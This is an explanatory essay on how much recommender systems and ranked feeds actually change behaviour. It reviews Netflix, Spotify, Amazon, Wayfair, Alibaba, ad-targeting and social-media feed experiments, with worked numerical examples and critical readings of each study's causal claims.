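The program starts with arbitrary factors and adjusts them until its predictions fit the known ratings as closely as possible, without anyone labelling which films are romantic. Engineers choose how many factors to use but not what they represent, as *Recommender Systems* (2023) explains. Some factors match a recognisable quality such as quirkiness, and others make no sense to people, according to Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*.

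Star ratings mattered when Netflix sent DVDs by post, because they were the main sign that a customer had watched a disc. With streaming, the company can record what people watch, when and on which device they watch it, and which recommendations they pass over.

Basic matrix factorisation ignores the order of events. Suppose a father played forty cartoons for his children last winter and has watched three Korean thrillers this week. One fixed set of factors would blend the two. A sequence model reads his viewing history in order and recalculates his factors after each title, so it can learn that this week's thrillers are a better guide to what he will want to watch tonight. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, for adverts, modelling the order and timing of people's actions captures their interests more fully than hand-designed inputs do. Netflix once had many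 separate models, each with its own hand-designed inputs, such as counts of a viewer's actions over various periods. In a 2025 talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Yesu Feng of Netflix described replacing them with one large shared model.

### The billion-dollar estimate

*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), written by two Netflix employees, is the company's fullest public account of its system. A typical homepage then had about 40 rows, with up to 75 titles in each. Consumer research suggested that a member would look at 10 to 20 titles and lose interest after 60 to 90 seconds. Members used the homepage to find the titles that made up two-thirds of their streaming hours. The recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of all hours streamed, and the rest came from search.

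Gomez-Uribe and Hunt thought that personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations. They wrote that this work had cut the share of subscribers leaving each month by several percentage points over the years, so subscribers paid for longer and Netflix had fewer to replace. With 65 million members, $1 billion comes to about $15 per member per year.

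Gomez-Uribe and Hunt did not publish the calculation or say what they were comparing the system with. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), by Netflix researchers, treats the figure as the value of matrix factorisation over a list of popular titles, but the 2015 article does not define it that way. Netflix was also changing from a DVD business into a streaming service with its own series, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt don't explain how they separated the effect of the recommender from the effect of better things to watch. They report more modest effects from A/B tests. It took a very meaningful improvement to change retention by even 0.1%, and many successful tests raised viewing by too little to affect retention.

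The 80% figure is easier to misread because it includes viewing that would have happened without recommendations. Someone who has seen posters for a new film all week may open Netflix, find the film at the top of the homepage and click on it. Netflix counts the two hours she spends watching as influenced by the recommender, but she would have searched for the title if it hadn't been there. The share of viewing that passes through recommendations would equal the share they cause only if people would otherwise have watched nothing.

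### A model of one day's choice

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates the causal share by fitting a structural model to the viewing of about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025. These users could choose from about 7,000 titles. In the model, a user watches one title or nothing each day. Each title's score combines how well it matches the user's current taste, a bonus if it is recommended, and a random element. A sequence model calculates the user's taste from past viewing. The bonus depends on the title and on whether it fills the banner at the top of the homepage or is among the first 25 or first 100 recommendations.

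To turn the scores into probabilities, the model gives each choice a weight and divides it by the total. For example, if "watch nothing" has a weight of 1, a thriller 0.3 and a comedy 0.2, the total is 1.5 and the user watches the comedy with a probability of 13.3%. If Netflix recommends the comedy and the bonus doubles its weight to 0.4, the probability rises to 0.4/1.7, or 23.5%. Of that gain of 10.2 percentage points, 2.4 come from the thriller, and the other 7.8 are extra viewing for Netflix, from evenings when the user would have watched nothing.

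The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers. Comparing people who saw a recommendation with people who didn't would therefore mix the effect of the recommendation with the effect of their taste. Zielnicki and colleagues instead compare users who were similar by the recommender's measures but saw different recommendations. Netflix creates some of these differences deliberately by adding randomness to the homepage to learn more about its users.

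In March 2026, Mitchum said this deliberate randomness made the model possible. The abstract of the version revised that June is more cautious. It describes the variation as "observational", and the researchers treat exposure to a recommendation as random once they have accounted for what they know about the user, the title and the circumstances. If the recommender used information about people's tastes that the model lacks, the bonus would include some of the effect of those tastes, and recommendations would look more powerful than they are. The researchers got similar bonuses when they fitted the model to data from a true experiment, which is reassuring.

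That experiment also tested the whole model. For five weeks, Netflix showed each of eight groups of about a million users more of one category, such as unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The researchers measured how viewing shifted, then used the model, which they had fitted only to users with the normal homepage, to predict the same shifts. The predictions and the measurements had a correlation of 0.86. This is good evidence that the model can predict how users substitute one title for another when the homepage changes a little. However, the changes were no bigger than those in Netflix's routine tests, and the researchers went on to use the model to study the effects of replacing every recommendation.

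### Sixteen, twelve or four per cent

They simulated three replacements for the current recommender. Engagement is the probability that a user watches anything on a given day, and the last column is an index of how concentrated viewing is on a few titles.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
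| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

All three figures describe the same recommender, but the size of its effect depends on what it is compared with. No sensible company would fill its homepage at random, so the 16% is mostly useful as a check on the 80%. Even with useless recommendations, people would still watch on most of the days when they watch now. Compared with a popularity list, a simple rule that needs no machine learning, the current system raises engagement by nearly 14% (from 88 to 100). That is large by the one-tenth convention, if people care about engagement. Compared with the kind of method Netflix used ten years earlier, the gain is about 4%, which is incremental.

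Matrix factorisation, a method that won a prize in 2009, provides two-thirds of the benefit of personalising the homepage. On its own, it closes 8 of the 12 points between the popularity list and the current system.

Even the 4% may overstate the progress of the last decade. Zielnicki and colleagues used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which they say does not represent any system Netflix ran. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described a 2015 system that blended personal signals with popularity and recent trends, and a well-tuned blend would probably have done better than the plain version. The popularity list is also a weak baseline, because an editor could at least offer different lists to children and adults, or to people who watch in Spanish.

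According to the paper, the simulation also has an error in the other direction. People follow Netflix's suggestions partly because past suggestions were good, and in the simulation that trust stays intact even when the homepage fills with random titles. Real viewers would learn to ignore the suggestions, so the losses could be larger than the simulation shows. The published results don't show which error is bigger.

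Aridor and colleagues report a real experiment that can be compared with the simulation. From February to April 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for one group of users and gave another group every improvement as it came out. The groups totalled about 8.6 million subscribers. After 60 days, the group with the improvements had watched for 0.37% more hours and on 0.21% more days. These effects are tiny but very precisely measured, and they are typical of A/B tests on a mature product.

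The two studies are not fully consistent. At a gain of 0.21% every two months, Netflix would make up the 4% deficit of matrix factorisation in a little over three years, rather than ten. Progress may have been unusually fast in 2025, or the model may understate the decade's gains. Some improvements may also wear off as the catalogue and the audience change, in which case adding up the results of short tests exaggerates long-run progress.

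Five of the six researchers behind the simulation work at Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. The sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor. All the researchers on the 60-day experiment were Netflix employees at the time. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the 4% figure is modest. But Netflix has an interest in finding that its recommender is valuable, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis without the company's viewing records.

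### Why people watch what Netflix recommends

People who see a recommendation for a title are far more likely to watch it than an average user who does not see one. Zielnicki and colleagues divide that difference into three parts. Existing taste accounts for 51.3%, because Netflix recommends the title to people who were already more likely to watch it. Mere exposure, the boost a title would get from appearing on an average user's homepage, accounts for 6.8%. The remaining 41.9% is targeting, the extra boost from showing the title to people who respond more than average to seeing it recommended.

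As a rough illustration, if 10 in every 10,000 average users would watch a title on a given day without a recommendation, the study's estimate implies that about 30 would watch it if it were recommended to them. Among the users Netflix selects for the recommendation, the percentages above imply that about 300 in every 10,000 watch the title when they see it recommended, and about 160 would have watched it anyway. So for a typical recommended title, recommendations cause slightly less than half of the viewing that passes through them. Even the other 140 are not all extra viewing for Netflix, since some of those users would have watched something else.

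The model assumes that a given title in a given position gets the same bonus for everyone, so differences in response come from taste rather than suggestibility. In the earlier example, doubling the comedy's weight raised its chance by 10 percentage points. For someone less keen on comedies, with a starting weight of 0.02, the same doubling would add only about 1.5 points. The split of the 48.7% between exposure and targeting therefore depends partly on the form of the equation.

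Moderately popular titles gain the most from targeting, because a sizeable minority would enjoy them but might never come across them. Most people already know the biggest hits and will find them unaided. Very obscure titles appeal to few people and generate too little viewing for a program to learn who those people are. The 60-day experiment supports this. The improved recommender moved viewing away from the top 5% of titles, mostly towards the next 45%, and hardly changed the bottom half's share.

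### Variety for the audience and for each person

The concentration figures in the table come from an index that adds up the squares of each title's share of viewing. If 100 titles had equal shares, the index would be 0.01, and with 50 it would be 0.02. A rise of 42.5% is therefore like going from 100 equally watched titles to 70, and the rise under matrix factorisation is like going from 100 to about 73. By this measure, the current recommender gives Netflix's audience much more variety than either alternative, and nearly as much as random suggestions would. But the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, changes by about 1% or less in all three simulations, so whether Netflix's recommender can be said to increase variety depends heavily on the measure used.

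An audience can spread over more titles while each person in it sticks to fewer kinds of title. The clearest evidence comes from Spotify, the music and podcast service. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, all of them saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app. One group got the ten most popular among people of their own age group, gender and country. A neural network chose the other group's ten, based mainly on the music they listened to.

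The personalised group played 28.9% more podcasts. Unlike Netflix's 12%, this was measured directly against a popularity list, and the list was better than the one in the Netflix simulation. The two results are still hard to compare, because everyone in the Spotify experiment was new to podcasts, so listening started very low, and podcasts may have replaced time spent on music. Spotify also removed the row once a user had played or followed any podcast, so the row could do little except get people started. Consistent with this, Holtz and colleagues found that 36% more people tried a podcast, while those who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer.

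Among people who played at least one podcast, those in the personalised group spread their listening over fewer categories, such as comedy and true crime, and their average score for individual variety was 11.5% lower. But listeners differed more from one another, and variety across the group was 6.0% higher. For example, two people might each play one news podcast and one comedy podcast from the popular list. If personal recommendations instead lead one to play two news podcasts and the other two comedies, each hears less variety and the two have less in common.

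Recommendations do not always narrow what each person consumes. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety overall. On Spotify, the effects shrank quickly after the two weeks of personal recommendations ended, though years of them might narrow people's tastes more lastingly. Netflix users with the improved recommender watched 1.2% more distinct titles, but the extra titles may have been in genres they already watched.

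### More viewing and better viewing

Zielnicki and colleagues explicitly decline to say how much recommendations benefit viewers, and Holtz and colleagues leave the same question to future research. Engagement could rise because people find better films or because they stay up too late watching.

The 60-day experiment offers a little evidence that the improved recommender helped people find more titles they liked, though the average title they watched was no better. Its users watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But they watched a slightly smaller share of their titles for that long, and gave a slightly smaller share a thumbs-up. Aridor and colleagues think this is because people added titles to their usual ones, and viewers tend to like each further title a bit less.

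Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that because Netflix in 2015 earned its money from monthly fees, which members could easily stop paying, maximising revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members got. The argument is stronger for Netflix than for a site funded by advertising, since an extra hour of viewing earned Netflix nothing unless it helped to keep a subscriber. It is weaker in practice, because retention changes too little to guide most decisions and Netflix also relies on viewing time.

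Viewing time can also understate the benefit of recommendations. If someone would have watched a film that evening anyway, finding a good one in one minute instead of ten saves her nine minutes of scrolling but doesn't change her viewing time.

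## Recommendations and targeted adverts in online retail

Online shops recommend goods much as Netflix recommends films, but they can also record what people buy. The best-known statistic about these recommendations, that they produce 35% of Amazon's sales, comes from a 2013 estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey, according to *Product Recommendation Statistics That Actually Matter for Ecommerce ROI (2026)*, a page from the software company Clerk.io. Alsup (2018) includes Netflix as well, writing in *How valuable are online product recommendations?* that 35% of what consumers purchase on Amazon and 75% of what they watch on Netflix "come from product recommendations".

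"Come from" may mean only that the buyer reached the product through a recommendation, even if they would have bought it anyway. Netflix's own figure of 80% of hours streamed may have the same problem. Someone who buys a printer and then clicks on the suggested ink cartridges would have needed ink anyway. Anuj Kumar, a business professor quoted in the University of Florida's *How helpful are product recommendations, really?* (2018), called the McKinsey estimates "hard to believe".

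Clerk.io also reports that at one client, shoppers who clicked on recommendations bought 1.6 times as often as those who didn't. People who are about to buy something tend to look at more products, so this could easily be true even if the recommendations had no effect.

### Surges of interest on Amazon

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated how many of the product-page visits that came through Amazon's recommendations would have happened without them. They used the browsing histories of 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their data. Amazon's web addresses contained a code for the type of link a visitor had followed, so the researchers could tell a click on a recommendation from a search. From September 2013 to May 2014, about 30% of visits to product pages came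 through recommendations.

To find the share that recommendations caused, the researchers looked for products whose visits surged to at least five times the usual level within a day, such as a book whose author had just appeared on television. They then checked the products that Amazon recommended beside each one. If direct visits to those products, such as through searches, had also changed a lot, interest in them had probably changed too, so the researchers dropped the case. This left about 4,300 surges in which interest had jumped for one product and stayed roughly level for the products recommended beside it.

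A made-up product shows the calculation:

| | Views of the product | Clicks on its recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 100 | 12 |
| Day of the surge | 1,100 | 42 |
| Difference | +1,000 | +30 |

The extra 1,000 visitors made 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. Since interest in the recommended products had not otherwise risen, the method attributes all 30 to the recommendations. At the same rate, recommendations cause 3 clicks among the 100 visitors on a usual day. Those visitors make 12 clicks, so the other 9 come from people who would have found the recommended product another way.

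In the real data the rate was also about 3%, and about a quarter of the clicks on recommendations would not have happened without them. If the same share holds for all of Amazon's recommendations, they caused roughly 8% of visits to product pages.

The method assumes that surge visitors respond to recommendations as ordinary visitors do. If people who arrive after a television programme are less inclined to browse, they will click less, and the estimate will be too low. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence against such a difference, since surge visitors were more likely than others to have a strong interest in that type of product. But the products that surged were unusually popular, and e-books were over-represented among them. The researchers studied only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which is not tailored to each visitor. They regard a quarter as an upper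 limit, because shoppers would search harder if Amazon removed every recommendation.

The study measured page views because the toolbar data could not reliably identify purchases. If recommendations also caused a quarter of the purchases made through them, McKinsey's 35% would fall to about 9%, but nobody has tested this at Amazon. Experiments elsewhere found similar or smaller effects. Sharma and colleagues cite one by Belluf and colleagues, in which recommendations raised page views per user on a Latin American shopping site by 5% to 9%. In another, on a mobile games platform, Jannach and Hegelich estimated that personalised recommendations could have raised sales by up to 3.6% compared with having none.

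### A shop with and without recommendations

When Kumar criticised the McKinsey figures, he had already helped to run an experiment that measured purchases. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) reports the results. For nine weeks in 2015, a mid-sized American retailer showed four recommended products on each product page to half of its website's visitors and hid them from the other half.

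For each pair of products, the recommender counted how often in the previous 30 days people had viewed both in one visit, viewed one and bought the other, and so on. It multiplied these counts by fixed weights, added them up, and recommended the four products with the highest totals. Like Google's Navboost, this is closer to a table of counts than to a trained model.

Visitors bought something in 6.1% of their searches with recommendations, compared with 6.0% without them. The difference is only just statistically significant, and means that about 2% more searches ended in a purchase. Buyers with recommendations also paid about 40 cents less per product, when the products people looked at cost $39 on average. So the retailer's revenue probably rose proportionally less than its number of sales, while shoppers gained a little from the lower prices.

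Wan and colleagues also conclude that recommendations led people to products that suited them better. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices, because their measure of fit comes from the same scores that the recommender used to choose products. Visitors who follow the recommendations will tend to see high-scoring products, whether or not they like those products more.

The experiment gives another estimate of how many views would have happened anyway. Visitors who were shown recommendations viewed an average of 0.36 recommended products per search. Visitors who weren't shown any still viewed an average of 0.21 products per search that the system would have recommended, so about 58% of these views would have happened without recommendations. The share of clicks on recommendations that the recommendations caused could be higher than the remaining 42%, because the 0.36 includes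 products that people reached by other routes.

### Alibaba's seven-hour test

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Sun, Yuan and colleagues, reports a much larger effect in an experiment with 555,800 customers of the Chinese company Alibaba. The homepage recommender used personal data, such as past clicks and purchases, for half of the customers and only data about products and merchants for the other half. Without personal data, customers clicked on recommended products 75% less often and the value of purchases fell by 81%, according to USC Marshall's 2023 summary of the study.

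USC Marshall doesn't say whether the 81% covers everything these customers bought or only what they bought through the homepage. The second is far more plausible, because customers could still type what they wanted into the search box. If so, the figure includes purchases that moved from the homepage to search, and Alibaba's total sales fell by much less.

The test also lasted only seven hours, as Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) point out in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*. Someone who didn't see a suitable coat that afternoon may have bought one the next day. Customers used to finding things on the homepage had no time to learn to search instead, and Alibaba had no time to adapt. A company that permanently lost access to personal data could improve its bestseller lists, ask customers what they were looking for, or redesign the page. For these reasons, suddenly switching personalisation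 off can exaggerate its long-run value. But a short test could also understate that value, because customers might put up with a bad homepage for an afternoon but leave after a month of it.

### Two years at Wayfair

Korganbekova and Zuber ran a much longer test at the American furniture retailer Wayfair, where Zuber worked. It covered 9 million shoppers from January 2020 to December 2021. One group saw products in an order based on their own browsing. If they had clicked on blue dining chairs, for example, blue chairs moved towards the top on their next visit. The other group saw the bestsellers first.

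Among 635,267 people shopping for dining chairs, personalisation raised revenue by 2.1% and Wayfair's profit by 1.5%. These percentages are approximate because most of the shoppers bought nothing and the researchers used the logarithm of revenue, which is undefined at zero, so the result depends on how they adjusted the zeros. The gain is clearly incremental by the one-tenth convention, even though the baseline was a simple rule that needs no machine learning. Both groups saw ranked products and could search and filter, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of recommendation as a whole.

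Shoppers seem to have benefited too. Buyers in the personalised group were about 2% to 4% more likely to buy in the same category again over periods from one month to 500 days. This is some evidence, which a seven-hour test could not have provided, that they liked what they had bought.

Korganbekova and Zuber also report that personalisation made people 10% less likely to return a product, but only when they had bought one that the algorithm had picked for them. For other purchases by the same group, the return rate was about the same as in the bestseller group, so the fall across all purchases must have been smaller. The 10% isn't a purely experimental result, because shoppers chose for themselves whether to buy a personalised product.

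*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, also used a large randomised experiment, in which a retailer replaced bestseller lists with personalised ones. Shoppers who saw the personalised lists searched and bought more. The researchers then fitted a structural model to infer what the retailer's algorithm optimised for. They found that the algorithm gave some weight to profit, but that personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus.

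Newer tools have produced bigger gains in some tests. Columbia Business School reports randomised experiments, run between September 2023 and June 2024, with seven uses of generative AI in online retail, including chatbots, search and product descriptions. The most successful of the seven raised sales by 16.3%. These tools rely on general models instead of narrow recommenders. The series appears to include the query translation test by Fang and colleagues, in which sales rose by 2.9%.

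### New sales and moved sales

A recommendation can move a sale from one product to another without creating a new sale. Wan and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and Hosanagar of links between substitute products, such as two similar shirts. Adding a link from one product to another raised the second product's sales by 24.5%. The first product's page got 7% more views, but each view was 8.5% less likely to end in a sale, so its sales fell by about 2%. A shop that counted only the second product's extra sales would overstate its gain.

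At Wayfair, personalisation moved sales towards smaller sellers. Those with below-median past revenue earned 20% more when shoppers saw personalised rankings, while total revenue rose by only 2.1%. Some of the smaller sellers' gain probably replaced sales of bestsellers. Similarly, in the Alibaba experiment, niche merchants lost the most when the recommender couldn't use personal data.

None of these experiments can detect sales that moved from other companies, which is also true of the evidence on eBay's exports to Latin America. A shopper who buys a chair from Wayfair instead of a local shop gains only if the chair is better, cheaper or quicker to find.

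The experiments also don't measure changes in price, because both groups of shoppers face the same sellers. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, finds that if prices stay fixed, personalised recommendations benefit shoppers and hardly change the platform's revenue. But a seller whose lamps appear mainly to people who like that style might lose few customers by charging more, and shoppers would then lose some of the benefit.

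A ranking can also work against shoppers directly. *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (Human and Jones, 2024), research for the British government, found that commercially focused rankings led people to overspend compared with random rankings or rankings designed to help them.

### Adverts as paid recommendations

A targeted advert is a recommendation that a seller pays for. The platform predicts how likely each user is to respond to each advert, and typically combines that prediction with the seller's bid. Suppose one shop offers $20 for each sale, and the platform predicts a 0.5% chance that a user will buy from that shop. Another shop offers $8, and the predicted chance is 2%. Showing the first advert is worth an average of 10 cents to the platform and showing the second is worth 16 cents, so the second shop wins the space despite its lower bid.

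The effect of adverts, like that of unpaid recommendations, is hard to measure because the people most likely to respond are often those who would have bought anyway. Suppose a shop spends $4,000 on adverts and 300 of the people who see them become customers. The adverts appear to cost about $13 per customer. But if 200 people in an equally large group that didn't see the adverts also become customers, the shop has gained only 100 customers from the adverts, at $40 each.

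Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and Moakler (2022) estimated the advertising cost per additional customer for tens of thousands of advertisers on Meta's platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram. Many shops tell Meta which users bought something on their websites, and Meta uses this to find similar people. The researchers compared the usual system with one that aimed adverts at people likely to click, since Meta can observe clicks without data from other sites. Without the outside data, an additional customer cost the typical advertiser roughly a third more.

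That is a large effect on advertisers' costs, but it may overstate what would happen if every advertiser lost the data. The experiments changed only a small part of Meta's advertising, so the price of advertising space stayed the same. If all adverts became less effective, advertisers would bid less for space, and Meta would bear part of the loss. Meta would also have reason to develop a better substitute for the data than aiming for clicks.

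eBay's experiments with search advertising gave a much less favourable result. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, first studied adverts that appeared when people searched for eBay by name. When eBay stopped paying for them on some search engines, more than 99% of the lost clicks came back through the ordinary, free links. The company then switched off its other Google search adverts in about 30% of American metropolitan areas for two months. Sales there hardly changed, and the researchers estimated that eBay had been losing about 60 cents of every dollar it spent on these adverts.

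The adverts brought in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have bought from eBay anyway. A little-known shop would probably get more from the same adverts, because fewer people would think of visiting it without them.

Even an accurate cost per additional customer measures only the effect on the advertiser. If two shoe shops each spend $400 on adverts and take ten customers from the other, an experiment at either shop would correctly find ten additional customers at $40 each. Yet together the shops sell no more shoes than they would without advertising, and they have spent $800. Their customers benefit only if the adverts lead them to shoes they like better or to lower prices.

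## Ranked feeds on social media

Social media platforms order the posts in a feed much as they choose adverts, by predicting how each user will respond. Since nobody bids for an ordinary post, the platform decides how much each kind of response should count.

For each post, a program estimates the probability that the user will click, reply, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose a user could see either a photograph of a friend's new baby or an angry post about a tax. A click has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 2:

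| | Click | Reply | Share | Score if a reply has a weight of 2 | Score if a reply has a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photograph | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Angry post | 5% | 6% | 2% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The post about the baby ranks first with the lower weight on replies, and the post about the tax ranks first with the higher one. The order changes once a reply counts for more than 3.25 clicks, even though the predictions stay the same. Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but the weights are a business decision, so an experiment on one platform's feed tests that decision as well as the software.

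Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet. Twitter became X that July. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that X's ranking gives particular weight to replies.

The usual baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It needs no machine learning, but it isn't neutral, because an account that posts forty times a day takes up forty times as much space as one that posts once.

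### What rises to the top

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to rate tweets from their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, which would move a typical tweet in the chronological feed from the middle to about the 68th percentile for anger. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations.

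Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each user most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided, though the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

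In the Stanford study, 715 X users completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. According to the researchers, this happens because people often respond to posts they object to, and the software then shows them more such posts, even when their replies are angry.

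William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that allows outsiders to do this. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People with this feed thought the two parties' supporters were more hostile to each other, but their posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly.

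The third feed demoted toxic posts and people who posted constantly. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did, which is evidence that a less toxic feed need not be duller. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and they had chosen a site where nobody has to use an engagement-based feed.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Ranking clearly changes what people see. To find out whether it also changes what they think, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months.

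These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Yet their political knowledge, their views on issues and their affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters, did not change significantly. Related experiments in the same project gave similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes one that cut the amount people saw from sources that shared their politics. Another removed reshared posts, and neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

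During the study, Meta changed the normal Facebook ranking that was being compared with a chronological feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election, many of them to demote unreliable news. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24%. The original article had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, and some of that gap may have come from the emergency changes.

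The drop began on 3 November, so it covered about 50 of the study's 90 days. If the emergency changes caused all of it, a rough correction puts the normal algorithm's share of untrustworthy content about 32% below the chronological feed's, instead of 41%, which is still a sizeable gap. But the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect of the emergency changes.

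Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They had also warned in the original article that a different ranking system might give different results, and they stood by their conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

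The reply accurately describes what the experiment compared. It also concedes that the results may not apply to Facebook's usual algorithm, which the company restored in March 2021 and which most readers wanted to know about. The criticism does less to weaken the finding on attitudes, because the chronological group saw far more untrustworthy content than the other group and its views still did not measurably change. However, if the usual algorithm makes people more hostile and the emergency version did not, the experiment would not have detected that effect.

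Meta paid for the research and supplied 12 of the co-authors, but had no right to approve the article before publication. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission", a phrase quoted in a comment on a later paper from the project (University of Technology Sydney, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026).

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

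Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) without needing the company's permission, because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them finished. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

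| | On chronological feed before, stayed | On chronological feed before, switched to algorithm | On algorithmic feed before, stayed | On algorithmic feed before, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
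| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching on X's feed algorithm moved people's views on current issues to the right, and switching it off did not move them back. On an index of all the questions about policy and the news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, that such effects are conventionally considered small but had appeared in only seven weeks. On the question about Trump, the difference was about one person in 18, or 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1 point to about 10. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

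The researchers used a browser extension to compare the algorithmic feed with the chronological one. The algorithmic feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more with a conservative slant, but only 3% more with a liberal slant. Elon Musk's purchase of the site the year before can't fully explain the tilt towards conservative posts, because an earlier study of the algorithm's introduction in 2016 had found that it favoured right-wing content.

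People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow the conservative activists it showed them. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led them to, which could explain why their opinions stay the same.

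The other possibility is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. The results held after adjusting for these differences, but the researchers can't rule out a difference in personality. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the gap between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and switching it off is nearly three times its standard error, as calculated from the published margins of error.

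### Moving only the hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only one aspect of the feed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, whereas a chronological feed changes many at once. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For some participants the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, and for others it added more of them.

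*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the article, describes the experiment. It ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, whose feeds were unchanged for the first three days. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals came close to zero.

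Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of the recent rise in American partisan hostility. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the shifts were measured the day after a week-long treatment and may not be as lasting as a three-year trend. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling (by 5 points out of 100), but the difference was no longer detectable in the final survey.

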